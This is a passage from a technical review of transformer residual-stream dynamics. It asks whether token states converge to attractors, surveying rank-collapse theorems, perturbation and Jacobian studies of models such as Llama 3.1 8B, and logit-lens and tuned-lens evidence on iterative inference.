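Dong and colleagues also argued that layer normalisation has no effect on rank collapse. *On the Role of Attention Masks and LayerNorm in Transformers* (Wu, Ajorlou and colleagues, 2024) showed that this was wrong. Its analysis models the layers as discrete steps rather than continuous time, and covers the causal mask used in models like GPT and Llama, which lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens.

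Without normalisation, tokens collapse towards a common state even with a causal mask, as long as the weights stay within certain limits. This happens because every token can still attend to the first one. Normalisation can prevent the collapse with some value matrices, but not if every value matrix is orthogonal, meaning that it only rotates or reflects vectors.

Their counterexample needs only two tokens in two dimensions. With one choice of its free parameter, the value matrix turns a state $(a, b)$ into $(a, 2a+b)$. The first token attends only to itself and can stay at $(0, 1)$. Suppose the second token is at $(-0.5, -0.87)$ and attends equally to both. The average is $(-0.25, 0.07)$, which the value matrix turns into $(-0.25, -0.43)$, and normalisation stretches this back to $(-0.5, -0.87)$. The value matrix cancels the first token's pull, so the second token stays 150 degrees away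 from it. A second token that starts at $(-1, 0)$ moves to the same place, so this position is an attractor that keeps the tokens apart.

More generally, Wu and colleagues prove that some weights give equilibria of every rank at once, from one to full, and that a substantial set of inputs never collapses. In simulations, the equilibria attracted only states in fairly small regions. The theorems leave out skip connections and MLPs, and they don't show that training finds such weights.

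Álvarez-López, Geshkovski and Ruiz-Balet added an MLP to the particle model in *Perceptrons and localization of attention's mean-field landscape*, a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML. They found that when attention attracts, the highest-energy arrangement is still a single cluster, and the MLP determines where on the sphere it lies. In ten simulations with the same weights and different random starts, clusters formed in different places under attention alone, but in largely the same places with the MLP.

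Attention that repels tokens would spread them out evenly on its own, but adding an MLP can make them form clusters. With the MLP, the tokens generally come to rest at separate points. On a circle and for large $\beta$, no tight cluster in a stable arrangement can hold more than about 57% of the tokens, so they cannot all collapse into one. Simulated clusters in up to 50 dimensions also stayed below this limit.

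Álvarez-López and colleagues get these results by tying each neuron's output weights to its input weights, so that the MLP's push always follows the slope of an energy function. A trained MLP doesn't have this constraint, so its push may not follow the slope of any energy function.

### One attention step as one step downhill

Ramsauer and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, linked attention to attractors in another way. A Hopfield network is a model of memory that stores patterns as low points of an energy. Given a damaged pattern, it updates its state repeatedly until it reaches the stored one. Their version has stored patterns $x_1, \ldots, x_N$, a state $\xi$, and the energy

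$$E(\xi) = -\frac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_{i} e^{\beta\langle x_i, \xi\rangle} + \frac{1}{2}\|\xi\|^2 + \text{constant}.$$

The gradient of this energy at $\xi$ is $\xi - \sum_i p_i x_i$, where the $p_i$ are the softmax of the scores $\beta\langle x_i, \xi\rangle$. A gradient descent step with step size 1 therefore replaces $\xi$ with $\sum_i p_i x_i$, which is the attention formula. The state $\xi$ corresponds to the current token's query, and the stored patterns $x_i$ correspond to the keys of the tokens it attends to.

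With stored patterns at 1 and −1 on a line and $\beta = 2$, a state that starts at 0.5 moves to 0.76, 0.91 and 0.95, then settles near 0.96. This low point is an attractor. When the patterns are far apart relative to $1/\beta$, a single step lands very close to a stored pattern, so one attention head could retrieve a pattern within one layer.

The argument doesn't apply to the whole stack of layers. Each layer takes only one step. The next layer has different key matrices and works on changed token states, so its step goes down a different energy surface, whose low points may be elsewhere. The residual connection also alters each step, because it adds the old state to the result. In the example, a state that starts at 0.5 would go to 1.26, then 2.25, and would keep growing by about 1 each time. Value matrices and MLPs add further changes that the energy doesn't include.

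### Clustering in trained and untrained models

Geshkovski and colleagues compared their theory with a trained model, ALBERT XLarge, which suits the theory because it applies the same block of weights at every layer and lets each token attend to the whole text. They ran one Wikipedia paragraph through the model and measured the cosine between every pair of tokens. The cosines of more and more pairs approached 1 by the last of the 24 layers, and the clustering grew stronger when they ran the block 48 times.

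In 2026 a series of posts on the forum LessWrong extended the test to more models. The first post, *Part 1: Do Metastable Token Clusters Exist in Trained Transformers?*, covers four sizes of GPT-2, two of ALBERT, and BERT. The prompts include encyclopedia text, poetry, French prose, Python code, and a control made only of full stops. Among other things, the post measures the share of token pairs whose cosine similarity exceeds 0.9.

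| Model | Share of pairs with cosine above 0.9 |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, trained | reaches about 0.87–0.97 on real prompts |
| GPT-2 large and XL, trained | about 0.01–0.16 |
| GPT-2 large, untrained | levels off around 0.75 |
| ALBERT base, trained, at its usual 12 layers | about 0 |
| ALBERT base, trained, run for longer | about 1 |
| ALBERT base, untrained | 1 by about layer 3 |
| ALBERT XLarge, trained, up to 48 layers | below about 0.30 |

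*Part 1* concludes that the architecture pushes tokens together and that training slows the collapse. Comparing trained and untrained copies of the same model supports this, at least for GPT-2 large and ALBERT base. ALBERT base is especially informative because its layers share weights, which is one of the theory's main assumptions. But its tokens collapse only when it runs well beyond the depth it was trained for.

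The particle model also predicts that the energy rises with depth. It generally did in the untrained models, but in every experiment with a trained model it fell at some point. Trained models therefore do not always increase this energy, even where tokens cluster.

The measurements can't show that attention causes the clustering, because the experiments used complete models and a high cosine can arise without any attraction. If a layer adds the same vector $(10, 0)$ to two perpendicular tokens at $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, they become $(11, 0)$ and $(10, 1)$. Their cosine rises from 0 to 0.995, although neither token has used information from the other. An MLP could easily add a shared vector like this. The clusters that the post found in every model are weaker evidence than the shares above, because its algorithm counts a single close pair as a cluster.

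Wu and colleagues found a similar mixture in trained BERT, GPT-2, T5 and ALBERT, using 3,000 Wikipedia excerpts. All four models kept full rank through every layer, but their tokens concentrated in a narrow range of directions. Full rank rules out complete collapse, but tokens can still be very close together, because even a tiny difference in a new direction counts towards the rank. The effective rank used in *Part 1* gives small differences less weight, and it fell to about 1.6 in GPT-2 small. However, a few very long vectors can lower the effective rank, because it also depends on vector length.

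### Agreement between tokens is different from settling

None of the collapse theorems covers a model like Llama 3.1 8B:

| Result | Skip connections | Normalisation | MLP | Value matrices | Long-run behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | no | no | no | limited in size | tokens become identical if they start close enough |
| Geshkovski and colleagues | yes | yes | no | identity | one cluster |
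| Wu and colleagues, collapse | no | yes | no | orthogonal | tokens become identical |
| Wu and colleagues, counterexample | no | yes | no | specially chosen | some inputs stay apart |
| Álvarez-López and colleagues, repelling case | yes | yes | yes, with tied weights | minus identity | more than one cluster |
| Llama 3.1 8B | yes | only on the inputs to attention and the MLP | yes | learned, different in each layer and head | no theorem |

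Tokens can still collapse when each layer has different weights, since the results of Dong and colleagues and Wu and colleagues both allow for this. The assumption about value matrices matters more, because nothing in training makes a value matrix act like the identity or a rotation, and the counterexample shows that other matrices can keep tokens apart indefinitely. The missing MLPs and the assumption of unlimited depth also matter. Depth matters because even in the particle model, tokens can stay in several separate clusters for the first 32 units of time.

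These theorems also don't establish whether a token's state settles. They concern the distances between different tokens in one prompt, whereas an attractor for the token "of" in the Eiffel Tower prompt concerns that token's own path through the layers. Suppose every value matrix rotates its input by 10 degrees, which the collapse theorem of Wu and colleagues permits. The tokens become identical, but their shared state keeps turning by 10 degrees at each layer. Tokens can also settle in different states, as in the two-token counterexample, where both stop moving while 150 degrees apart.

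A real model probably needs its tokens' states to stay distinct. If "Tower" and "of" had identical states halfway up the stack, later layers couldn't process them differently, and the model would make the same prediction after both words. Clustering across a prompt is therefore poor evidence that the state that produces "Paris" has reached an attractor, and disturbing that state is a more direct test.

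## Do trained models pull disturbed activations back?

The direct test for an attractor is to move the state partway up the stack, run the remaining layers, and compare the result with an undisturbed run. If $\delta$ is the displacement at layer $k$, and $h'$ marks the states of the disturbed run, the difference at the top is

$$h'_L - h_L = \delta + \sum_{l=k}^{L-1}\bigl(f_l(h'_l) - f_l(h_l)\bigr).$$

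The residual connection carries the disturbance $\delta$ through all later layers, so the state returns to its undisturbed value only if the later updates change by a total of about $-\delta$. The architecture doesn't produce this change by default, so the learned weights would have to.

### Moving the state to a new position

Fernando and Guitchounts tried a version of this test on Llama 3.1 8B. They recorded the last token's state before attention and before the MLP in each layer, which gives 64 states per forward pass. They then projected these states onto the top two principal components, the two directions in which the data vary most, so each forward pass becomes a curve of 64 points in a plane.

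Next they laid a grid over the map, usually 10 by 10 points. They converted each grid point back into a vector of 4,096 numbers and substituted it for the model's own state at layer 0, 7, 15, 23 or 31. The prompt was always "I'm sorry, Dave. I'm afraid I can't do that." Arrows on the map showed where the state went over the next 12 half-layers.

Their three write-ups of the experiment are not entirely consistent. In the conference version, Fernando and Guitchounts describe the result as preliminary and report that states displaced at layers 0 and 7 moved back towards their original positions. States displaced at later layers also moved in an orderly way, but not towards their original positions. The longer paper reports the best recovery for states displaced at layers 7, 15 and 23. States displaced at layer 0 often ended far from the normal path, and those displaced at layer 31 were affected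 even more drastically, although they had almost no layers left in which to recover.

Some of the disagreement may come from measuring different things, such as the direction a disturbed state first moves and where it ends up. In a post on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, Fernando and Guitchounts say that most displaced states were initially pulled back toward their normal path but did not rejoin it by the end of the pass. "Attractor-like" therefore means a pull that lasts several layers, mostly in the lower half of the model.

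Even that pull is hard to interpret, because the map shows only two coordinates. Suppose the normal state is (3, 1, 5) and a displaced state moves to (3, 1, −20). A map of the first two coordinates would show the two states at the same point, although they are still 25 apart in the third.

The displacement was also very crude. A state rebuilt from two coordinates has average values in the other 4,094 directions, so it loses nearly everything that distinguished this prompt from others. Even a grid point on the normal path differs from the state it replaces. If the earlier tokens keep their normal states, attention can also copy information back from them, and the pull would then come from the rest of the prompt. Fernando and Guitchounts acknowledge that the model may respond differently to subtler changes, and suggest adding noise or swapping in activations from other prompts.

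### Stable regions

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, used states from real prompts instead. The work came out of LASR Labs, a research programme in London. One pair of prompts was "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in". Call the last token's states after the first layer $A$ and $B$. The researchers ran the first prompt but replaced $A$ with

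$$A + \alpha(B - A)$$

for 50 values of $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. For each value they measured $d(\alpha)$, the distance between the resulting final-layer state and the normal one.

In Qwen2-0.5B, a small open-weight model, $d(\alpha)/d(1)$ stayed nearly flat, jumped somewhere in the middle, and then stayed nearly flat again. It would have risen in a straight line if the final state had moved in proportion to the disturbance. The difference in score between the two prompts' top predictions followed a similar curve. Janiak and colleagues call the flat stretches stable regions, and *Activation Plateaus* (2025) calls the same effect an activation plateau. Two prompts that differed only in their last word, "mist" or "dust", gave a nearly straight line, which the researchers took to mean that both states lay within one region.

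Training produces this pattern. In tests on 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token passages from English books, models with random weights gave nearly straight lines. The jump grew sharper during training and was also sharper in larger models of the OLMo and Qwen2 families. In Qwen2-1.5B, the jump remained but was smoother when the researchers changed the state after layer 7 instead of layer 1. They saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma.

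A workshop abstract, *Boundaries of stable regions in activation space of LLMs become sharper*, suggests that stable regions may contribute to error correction. This is plausible, because a small error in an early state would barely affect the result if the state were well inside a region. But a nearly unchanged result doesn't show that the disturbed state converged to the normal one.

One reason is that the curve shows how far the final state moves as a fraction of the distance between the final states of $A$ and $B$. Suppose $A$ and $B$ are 1 apart after the first layer and their final states are 100 apart. Setting $\alpha = 0.2$ moves the early state by 0.2. If the final state moves by 2, the curve rises by only 2% and looks flat, although the disturbance has grown tenfold.

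The second plateau is also ambiguous because $d$ measures only the distance from the final state for $A$. Final states that are all 100 away from that one could lie anywhere on a sphere around it. Janiak and colleagues also took a flat slice through three real states in OLMo-7B and measured how close each point's result came to all three. Training divided the slice into patches with sharp borders, so the region around $B$ is probably real too.

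Matching predictions alone are even weaker evidence of convergence. Because of the final normalisation, the states (1, 2) and (10, 20) give the same probabilities despite being about 20 apart.

Nor does a plateau require repeated attraction. The function

$$g(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-20(x-0.5)}}$$

turns 0 into 0.00005, 0.3 into 0.02, 0.7 into 0.98 and 1 into 0.99995. It has two plateaus and a sharp jump after a single application. Layers that simply decided which of two situations applied would produce the same curve, as would layers that pulled the state back step by step. Distinguishing the two would take measurements at every layer in between, not just at the last one.

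### Concept attractors

The hypothesis of concept attractors, from Chytas and Singh, is bolder. To support it, they fit the contraction $\phi(V) = MV + t$ separately for each concept. Given prompts $p_1, \ldots, p_N$ about, say, *The Lord of the Rings*, they look for the $M$, the $t$ and the number of repetitions $n$ that minimise

$$\sum_{j=1}^{N} D\bigl(h_l(p_j),\, \phi^{n}(h_0(p_j))\bigr).$$

Here $D$ is a distance and $l$ is the layer where the prompts cluster.

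A good fit wouldn't show that the layers contract. The formula compares only the end points, so the states at layers 1 to 23 could be nothing like the intermediate results of $\phi$. Some contraction will also fit any tight cluster well, however the model produced the cluster. For example, setting $M = 0$ and $t$ to the cluster's average gives a contraction that sends every prompt to that average in one step.

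A cluster at one layer also doesn't show that later layers hold the state in place, as they would if it had reached an attractor. Chytas and Singh find the clusters at layer 19 for programming languages, layer 24 for fictional worlds and layer 27 for natural languages, and the remaining layers then process the state further.

Chytas and Singh also use the cluster averages to control models. Adding the average for a target programming language at layer 19 made Llama 3.1 8B translate code into that language without being instructed to. Subtracting an average for toxic text at layer 16 cut a toxicity score from 71.6 to 37.7 in a test on Llama 2 7B. These results show that the averages contain information the model uses. They also show that the later layers did not undo these changes to the activations, since the output changed. Defenders of attractors could reply that the changes were large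 enough to move the state into another basin.

That reply works less well for another of their experiments, which disturbed the state at layer 16 to make the model generate more varied training examples from one instruction. The examples became more varied and stayed on task. A small model trained on them scored 69.3% on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, compared with 64.2% when the variety came from sampling at different temperatures. If the layers above 16 contracted strongly within a basin, they should have erased much of the variety that the disturbance introduced.

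### The Jacobian test

Instead of trying one displacement at a time, a researcher can calculate how the model responds to every small displacement at once. For the later layers of a model, the procedure is:

1. Run a text through the model and save the state $h_l$ at each layer.
2. Calculate each layer's Jacobian $J_l$ at that state.
3. Find the singular values of $J_l$. These are the factors by which the layer stretches small displacements along a set of perpendicular directions. If all of them are below 1, the layer contracts around that state.
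4. Multiply the Jacobians to get the combined effect of all the layers from $l$ to the top: $P_l = J_{L-1}\cdots J_{l+1}J_l$.

Fernando and Guitchounts did this in a second paper, *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, using 1,000 Wikipedia passages and three models: Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B. They averaged each layer's Jacobian over the passages and calculated its eigenvalues, the factors by which a matrix scales directions it maps onto themselves. If an eigenvalue is complex, the matrix rotates a pair of directions as well as scaling them. They found eigenvalues larger than 1 in size at every depth. In Llama's layers 5 to 19, 17% to 30% of the eigenvalues were that large.

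An average matrix can stretch a direction only if at least one of the averaged matrices stretches it too. So at every depth, the layer expanded some displacements for at least some passages. This rules out the simplest attractor account, in which every layer is a contraction, but layers could still contract displacements in most directions.

To describe the whole stack, the paper uses effective rank, which measures how many directions carry most of the stretching. With singular values $\sigma_i$,

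$$p_i = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}, \qquad \text{effective rank} = \exp\Bigl(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Bigr).$$

If seven singular values are equal and the rest are zero, the effective rank is 7.

| Model | Last layer alone | Whole stack |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | about 436 | 6.7 |
| OLMo 3 7B, before training | about 4,006 | about 326 |
| OLMo 3 7B, after training | not compared here | about 42 |
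| Gemma 4 E4B | not compared here | 5.9 |

Training causes most of this funnelling, since the two OLMo models have the same architecture. The numbers depend on the method. For Llama, and for OLMo's whole stack, the researchers kept only the 512 largest singular values, so those effective ranks could not exceed 512. The true values for Llama's last layer and for untrained OLMo may be much higher, which would make the funnelling stronger.

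A more serious limitation is that they ran each layer on the last token alone, so attention had no other tokens to draw on. If undisturbed tokens help bring a disturbed one back, these Jacobians would not capture that effect.

### Funnelling without settling

The low effective rank sounds like evidence for attractors, because it means that most displacements make little difference to the result compared with a few important ones. But effective rank depends only on the ratios between singular values, not on their size:

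| Singular values | Effective rank | Effect on a small displacement |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 1 | 1.06 | grows tenfold in one direction, keeps its size in the other |
| 0.1 and 0.01 | 1.06 | shrinks in both directions |
| 10 and 10 | 2 | grows tenfold in both directions |
| 0.1 and 0.1 | 2 | shrinks to a tenth in both directions |

The first two rows have the same effective rank, but no displacement shrinks in the first, while the second describes attraction to a point. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* describes about seven of Llama's 4,096 directions as surviving the whole stack. For that count, the other directions only have to be weak compared with the strongest, so displacements along them may not have disappeared.

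Funnelling could still make a model resistant to noise. If a stack strongly amplified just seven directions, a random displacement in 4,096 dimensions would have only about 4% of its length in them. A displacement along one of the seven would have a far larger effect. This may help explain how the same model can tolerate many disturbances and still be very sensitive to a few, whereas at an attracting point it would be sensitive to none.

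Eigenvalues alone also can't show what happens over a few steps. Consider the map $(x, y) \to (0.5x + 10y,\ 0.5y)$. Both its eigenvalues are 0.5, so every state converges to (0, 0). But a displacement of (0, 1) first becomes (10, 0.5), and is still longer than 1 after seven applications. The term $10y$, which feeds $y$ into $x$, causes this temporary growth. Matrices with this property are called non-normal.

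Fernando and Guitchounts tested the effect of the non-normal part of each averaged Jacobian by changing it while keeping the eigenvalues fixed. Removing it raised the effective rank of Llama's whole stack from 7.1 to 45.4, while doubling it lowered the rank to 2.5. Replacing it with random numbers of the same overall size raised the rank to about 216. The funnelling therefore depends heavily on how the trained layers feed some directions into others. Increasing the non-normal part also increased the overall size of the combined Jacobian by several orders of magnitude, which points to amplification rather than settling.

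### How training changes the stretching

Because the residual stream grows with depth, a displacement can get longer without the angle between the two runs increasing. Farid corrected for this when he measured how training changes two small models, Pythia-70M with six layers and Pythia-160M with twelve. For each layer he calculated

$$\tilde\Lambda_l = \log\sigma_l - \log\frac{\|h_{l+1}\|}{\|h_l\|},$$

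where $\sigma_l$ is the layer's largest singular value. A positive result means that the layer can stretch a displacement by more than the state itself grows. He also included all the tokens in a 16-token text, so attention could work normally.

| | Pythia-70M, before training | after | Pythia-160M, before training | after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average $\tilde\Lambda_l$ per layer | 0.75 | 2.32 | 0.59 | 2.17 |
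| Whole-stack exponent per layer | 0.87 | about 1.1 | 0.45 | 0.58 |

In Pythia-70M, the typical layer's maximum stretching of a disturbance, after accounting for the growth of the state, rose from about 2 times to about 10 times during training. It should have fallen if training made layers pull states together in every direction.

The whole stack changed much less, because the directions that consecutive layers stretch most became less aligned. For example, if one layer multiplies $x$ by 10 and $y$ by 0.1, and the next does the reverse, each stretches strongly but together they leave every displacement unchanged. Farid measures the ratio of the whole stack's stretching to what perfectly aligned layers would produce. On a logarithmic scale, training lowered this ratio from 0.67 to 0.36 in the six-layer model and from 0.52 to 0.22 in the twelve-layer model. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual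 Stream* similarly finds that the main output directions of one Llama layer overlap with the main input directions of the next about as much as random directions would.

Even so, the whole-stack exponent stayed positive. For Pythia-160M, an exponent of 0.58 over twelve layers means that the most sensitive displacement grows about 1,000 times, including any growth it shares with the state itself. Farid used only eight prompts. The largest singular value also describes only the most sensitive direction, so most displacements may behave quite differently, and larger models may too.

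### Oscillating trajectories

*The Geometry of Thought* (Anderson, 2026) reports that the model's state zigzags. The cosine between consecutive movements averaged about −0.4, meaning that each movement tends to reverse part of the previous one. The pattern appears in law, science, code and mathematics problems, and in Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Anderson suggests that attention and the MLP drive the state in opposing ways. If the state were settling, one might expect it to move smoothly towards a resting place instead.

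However, Anderson followed the final layer's state from one generated token to the next, so the result concerns generation, not the path of one token through the layers. Final-layer states alone also can't separate the effects of attention and the MLP.

The zigzag may not need a special explanation either. If the states at successive tokens were unrelated, with the same spread $s^2$ around their average, the cosine between consecutive movements would be about −0.5. The movements $h_{t+1} - h_t$ and $h_{t+2} - h_{t+1}$ share the state $h_{t+1}$ with opposite signs, so their average dot product would be $-s^2$, and each would have an average squared length of $2s^2$. A value of −0.4 is slightly less of a zigzag than unrelated states would give.

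Fernando and Guitchounts found something like oscillation across layers. In their first study, they plotted each of the 4,096 numbers in Llama's state against its rate of change. The plotted paths circled 10.74 times on average over the 64 half-layers, compared with about zero when the researchers shuffled the layers. They liken the circles to unstable periodic orbits. But any number that drifts up and down will circle such a plot in the same direction, because it moves right while rising and left while falling. The circles therefore show that the numbers rise and fall over several layers, but don't show that the state repeats a cycle.

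The same study measured how far the undisturbed state moves at each step. Near a fixed point the steps should shrink towards zero, but in Llama they stayed roughly constant through the early layers and then grew, most steeply in the last third of the stack. The angle between consecutive states shrank with depth, so the state's direction changed less even as the state moved further.

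## Does each layer improve the model's prediction?

According to the iterative inference hypothesis, each layer moves the state in a direction that lowers the loss, so the prediction improves after every layer. This could happen even if the state never settles.

### From image features to falling loss

Greff and colleagues viewed successive layers as estimates of the same features and tested this idea on a 50-layer image classifier, using 5,000 ImageNet photographs. The network has four stages, each made of several blocks with residual connections. In the first three stages, the average error of the estimates was close to zero, as the researchers' formula requires, and the spread of the errors shrank from block to block. The last stage underestimated its features.

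Shrinking errors are weaker evidence than they seem, because nobody knows a feature's true value. Researchers have to use a stand-in, and if they choose the stage's own final output, some of the shrinkage is automatic. For example, if a stage takes 32 steps of equal length in unrelated directions, no step corrects anything, but the distance to the end point still falls from about 5.7 step lengths at the start to 4 halfway through and 0 at the end.

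The loss avoids this problem, since it compares the prediction with a correct answer from outside the network. Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, restated refinement in terms of the loss. Let $\mathcal{L}(h)$ be the loss if the network decoded the state $h$ immediately with its final classifier. For a small update, a first-order expansion gives

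$$\mathcal{L}(h_l + f_l(h_l)) \approx \mathcal{L}(h_l) + f_l(h_l)\cdot\nabla\mathcal{L}(h_l).$$

The gradient $\nabla\mathcal{L}$ points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. If its dot product with the update is negative and the update is small enough, the loss falls. Suppose the state is one number, the loss is $(h-2)^2$, and the state is 0, so the loss is 4 and the gradient is −4. An update of 0.1 gives a dot product of −0.4, close to the true change in loss of −0.39. An update of 5 also gives a negative dot product, but it overshoots the minimum and raises the loss to 9.

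Repeating the expansion at every layer gives

$$\mathcal{L}(h_L) \approx \mathcal{L}(h_0) + \sum_{l=0}^{L-1} f_l(h_l)\cdot\nabla\mathcal{L}(h_l).$$

Training lowers the left-hand side, so it favours updates that point in directions that lower the loss. But it only constrains the total, so a layer could raise the loss by 1 if that allowed a later layer to lower it by 3. For example, when a model has to find France before it can find Paris, the layer that finds France may not improve the immediate prediction, and may even make it worse. The derivation explains why a residual network would naturally learn refinement, but whether every layer refines the prediction has to be measured.

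Jastrzębski and colleagues measured the cosine between each block's update and the loss gradient in four image classifiers. It was negative for all blocks, most strongly in the later ones. Early blocks changed the state far more, in some networks by up to twice its length, which the researchers took as a sign that these blocks build new features. In the last five blocks of a 110-layer network, many corrections involved borderline images, where a change of less than 10% in probability would flip the answer.

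They also ran that network's last block 20 extra times, scaling down its output so that the state didn't explode. Accuracy on borderline test images rose from 43% to 53%, but there were only about 51 such images, so the gain was roughly five more correct answers. The loss on the whole test set got worse.

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) repeated the cosine measurement on the language model Pythia 6.9B. At each of its 32 layers, the cosine was negative at least 95% of the time, but its size never exceeded 0.05. That is still far more than chance would produce, because the vectors were so long. Each covered 2,048 tokens and had about 8.4 million numbers, and only 5% of random pairs of that length had a cosine below −0.0006.

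The layers therefore do tend to move downhill, but this is a small part of what they do. With a cosine of −0.05, the gradient's direction accounts for 0.25% of the update's squared length. The remaining 99.75% could prepare information for later layers, or could have little effect.

### Decoding an unfinished state

To follow the prediction itself, researchers decode the state partway up the stack. Starting from layer $l$, the model's actual output scores are

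$$\mathrm{Norm}\Bigl(h_l + \sum_{k=l}^{L-1} f_k(h_k)\Bigr)W^{out}.$$

The logit lens, which dates from 2020, drops the remaining updates:

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_l) = \mathrm{Norm}(h_l)\,W^{out}.$$

Suppose a state has only two numbers, (1, 2), and the vocabulary has three words. The output matrix scores "Paris" by the first number, "London" by minus the first number, and "the" by the second. Without normalisation, the scores are 1, −1 and 2. The softmax turns them into about 26% for "Paris", 4% for "London" and 71% for "the", so the lens's top prediction is "the".

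Belrose and colleagues recount that in GPT-2, predictions decoded in this way moved fairly steadily towards the final answer. This made the logit lens popular, but it worked badly on several later models. In BLOOM 560M and OPT 125M, the lens's top prediction was often the input token in more than half the layers. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens was so consistently biased towards some words that its average distribution differed from the model's by 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By the same measure, the outputs of Pythia 160M and the much larger Pythia 12B differ by 0.0068 bits.

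One cause is that later updates may not average out to zero. In the example, the later layers might reduce the second number by 2 regardless of the text. The logit lens omits this correction, so it gives "the" too high a probability. Another cause is that the same feature can have different directions at different depths.

Belrose and colleagues' tuned lens corrects for both with a learned matrix and a learned constant for each layer:

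$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_l(h_l) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_l h_l + b_l).$$

If $A_l$ leaves the state alone and $b_l$ is (0, −2), the state in the example becomes (1, 0). The lens now gives "Paris" about 67%, "the" 24% and "London" 9%. Training chooses $A_l$ and $b_l$ to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[D_{KL}(p \,\|\, q_l)\bigr],$$

where $p$ is the model's final distribution, $q_l$ is the lens's distribution, and $D_{KL}$ is a measure of their mismatch that is zero only when they are identical. The model's own weights stay fixed.

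In models with up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens predicted text much better than the logit lens, and its predictions tended to improve smoothly with depth. A correction trained for one layer also usually worked nearly as well on nearby layers. This is consistent with neighbouring layers encoding their predictions in similar ways.

### Better according to which target?

In *Uncovering Uncertainty in Transformer Inference*, Brothers, Tien and colleagues (2024) tested whether GPT-2 XL's predictions approach the correct word from layer to layer, and whether they approach the word the model eventually outputs. They gave the 48-layer model the beginnings of 330 English idioms and had it predict the last word. After each layer, they decoded the state with the plain logit lens and recorded $-\log q_l(w)$, where $w$ was either the idiom's real last word or the word the model eventually output.

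The median loss, measured against the actual next word, fell at nearly every layer. It fell even when the model's final answer was wrong, though less. This is some of the best direct evidence for the hypothesis, because the target came from outside the model and nobody had trained the lens to show progress. But the result covers only one small model, from a family on which the logit lens works well. It also describes medians, so individual predictions may have got worse at many layers.

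Brothers and colleagues also found that uncertain predictions converge less completely. At the last layer, the average loss against the model's own choice was 0.43 for correct answers and 1.91 for wrong ones, which correspond to probabilities of about 65% and 15%. A randomly chosen correct answer had a lower loss than a randomly chosen wrong one 92% of the time. The researchers suggest that the speed of convergence also reflects uncertainty, but the 92% figure uses only the last layer, so it shows that the model's final confidence is informative and doesn't test the speed. They add that the method would miss confident mistakes.

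Later layers can also bring a prediction closer to the model's final output while making it less accurate. Belrose and colleagues gave models several worked examples with wrong labels, then a new question of the same kind. In BLOOM 560M and two GPT-Neo models, the accuracy of the decoded answer peaked at an early layer, at around 0.40 to 0.45, and fell to chance by the last. So "improvement" here can't mean getting closer to the truth. This isn't necessarily a failure of iterative inference, because a model that imitates bad examples may be doing what its training rewards.

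### Early guesses and what replaces them

Gupta and colleagues used the tuned lens to see which words GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B predicted at each layer. The inputs were Wikipedia passages cut off at random points. Early predictions were mostly very common words. In Pythia-6.9B, the ten most common tokens made up more than 75% of the top predictions after the first layer, but only about a third of the final predictions.

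By the final layer, Pythia had replaced about 80% of its first-layer guesses that were among the ten most common tokens, and almost 100% of those outside the thousand most common.

Whether this counts as refinement depends on the probabilities behind the top word. Suppose "Paris" is correct, and three successive layers give these distributions:

| | "the" | "Paris" | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 30% | 5% | 3.0 |
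| Middle | 25% | 24% | 1.4 |
| Late | 10% | 60% | 0.5 |

The top guess changes completely, yet the loss falls at every step. A high replacement rate is therefore compatible with gradual improvement, but it would be equally compatible with a model whose guesses were no better than chance until layer 20 and then became correct all at once.

It is also unclear whether an early "the" is a guess at all. If a state contained no information about the text that the tuned lens could use, the lens would minimise its training error by always outputting the average of the model's final distributions, in which common words rank highest. Gupta and colleagues offer a similar explanation for the model, which they say falls back on word frequencies because it has gathered little context by the first layer, but the lens could be producing this result instead. A constant output like this even meets the condition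 Greff and colleagues set for an early estimate. If "Paris" is the model's answer in 1% of texts, a layer that always assigns it a 1% probability is right on average, although it has made no progress on any particular text.

Gupta and colleagues checked for bias in the lens by training a new one that gave the word "the" a thousandth of its usual influence. "The" was still the second most common top guess in early layers, which makes it less likely that the training procedure overfitted to frequent words. With the plain logit lens, rare tokens dominate the early layers instead. Gupta and colleagues reasonably attribute this to the logit lens's poor decoding there, but what the early layers seem to predict still depends largely on the choice of lens.

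One of three case studies covers tasks with a fixed set of answers, including the multiple-choice test MMLU and the sentiment test SST, with four worked examples in each prompt. About halfway through the layers, the permitted answers, such as A, B, C and D for MMLU, had risen to the top ranks, but their order kept changing in later layers. In Pythia-6.9B, the middle layers favoured A on MMLU, and "positive" stayed ahead on average on SST until the last layer.

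In the other two case studies, Gupta and colleagues recorded the average layer at which the model's final output token first became its top guess. One study used factual questions that the models answered correctly, and the other used ordinary text sorted by part of speech. Both models below have 32 layers.

| Token | Pythia-6.9B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner, such as "the" | about 5 | about 5 |
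| Noun, verb or adjective | about 20 | about 20 |
| One-token factual answer | 15 | 20 |
| First token of a longer factual answer | about 25 | about 25 |

The later tokens of a long answer became the model's top prediction at earlier layers. In Pythia, the three tokens of an answer like "New York City" became the top prediction at around layers 27, 20 and 12. Once the model has written "New York", the text already makes "City" easy to predict. The first token of a long answer took more layers to predict than the first token of a short one when the models recalled a fact correctly, but not when they recalled a wrong one.

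Gupta and colleagues conclude that easier predictions need less depth. The early arrival of determiners only weakly supports this. If the lens predicts "the" for nearly every text at layer 1, it will be right early whenever the answer is "the". The researchers also recorded when the token became the top prediction for the last time, and the pattern held, but a constant guess of "the" would produce the same result. Later evidence on problem difficulty bears more directly on whether easier predictions need less depth.

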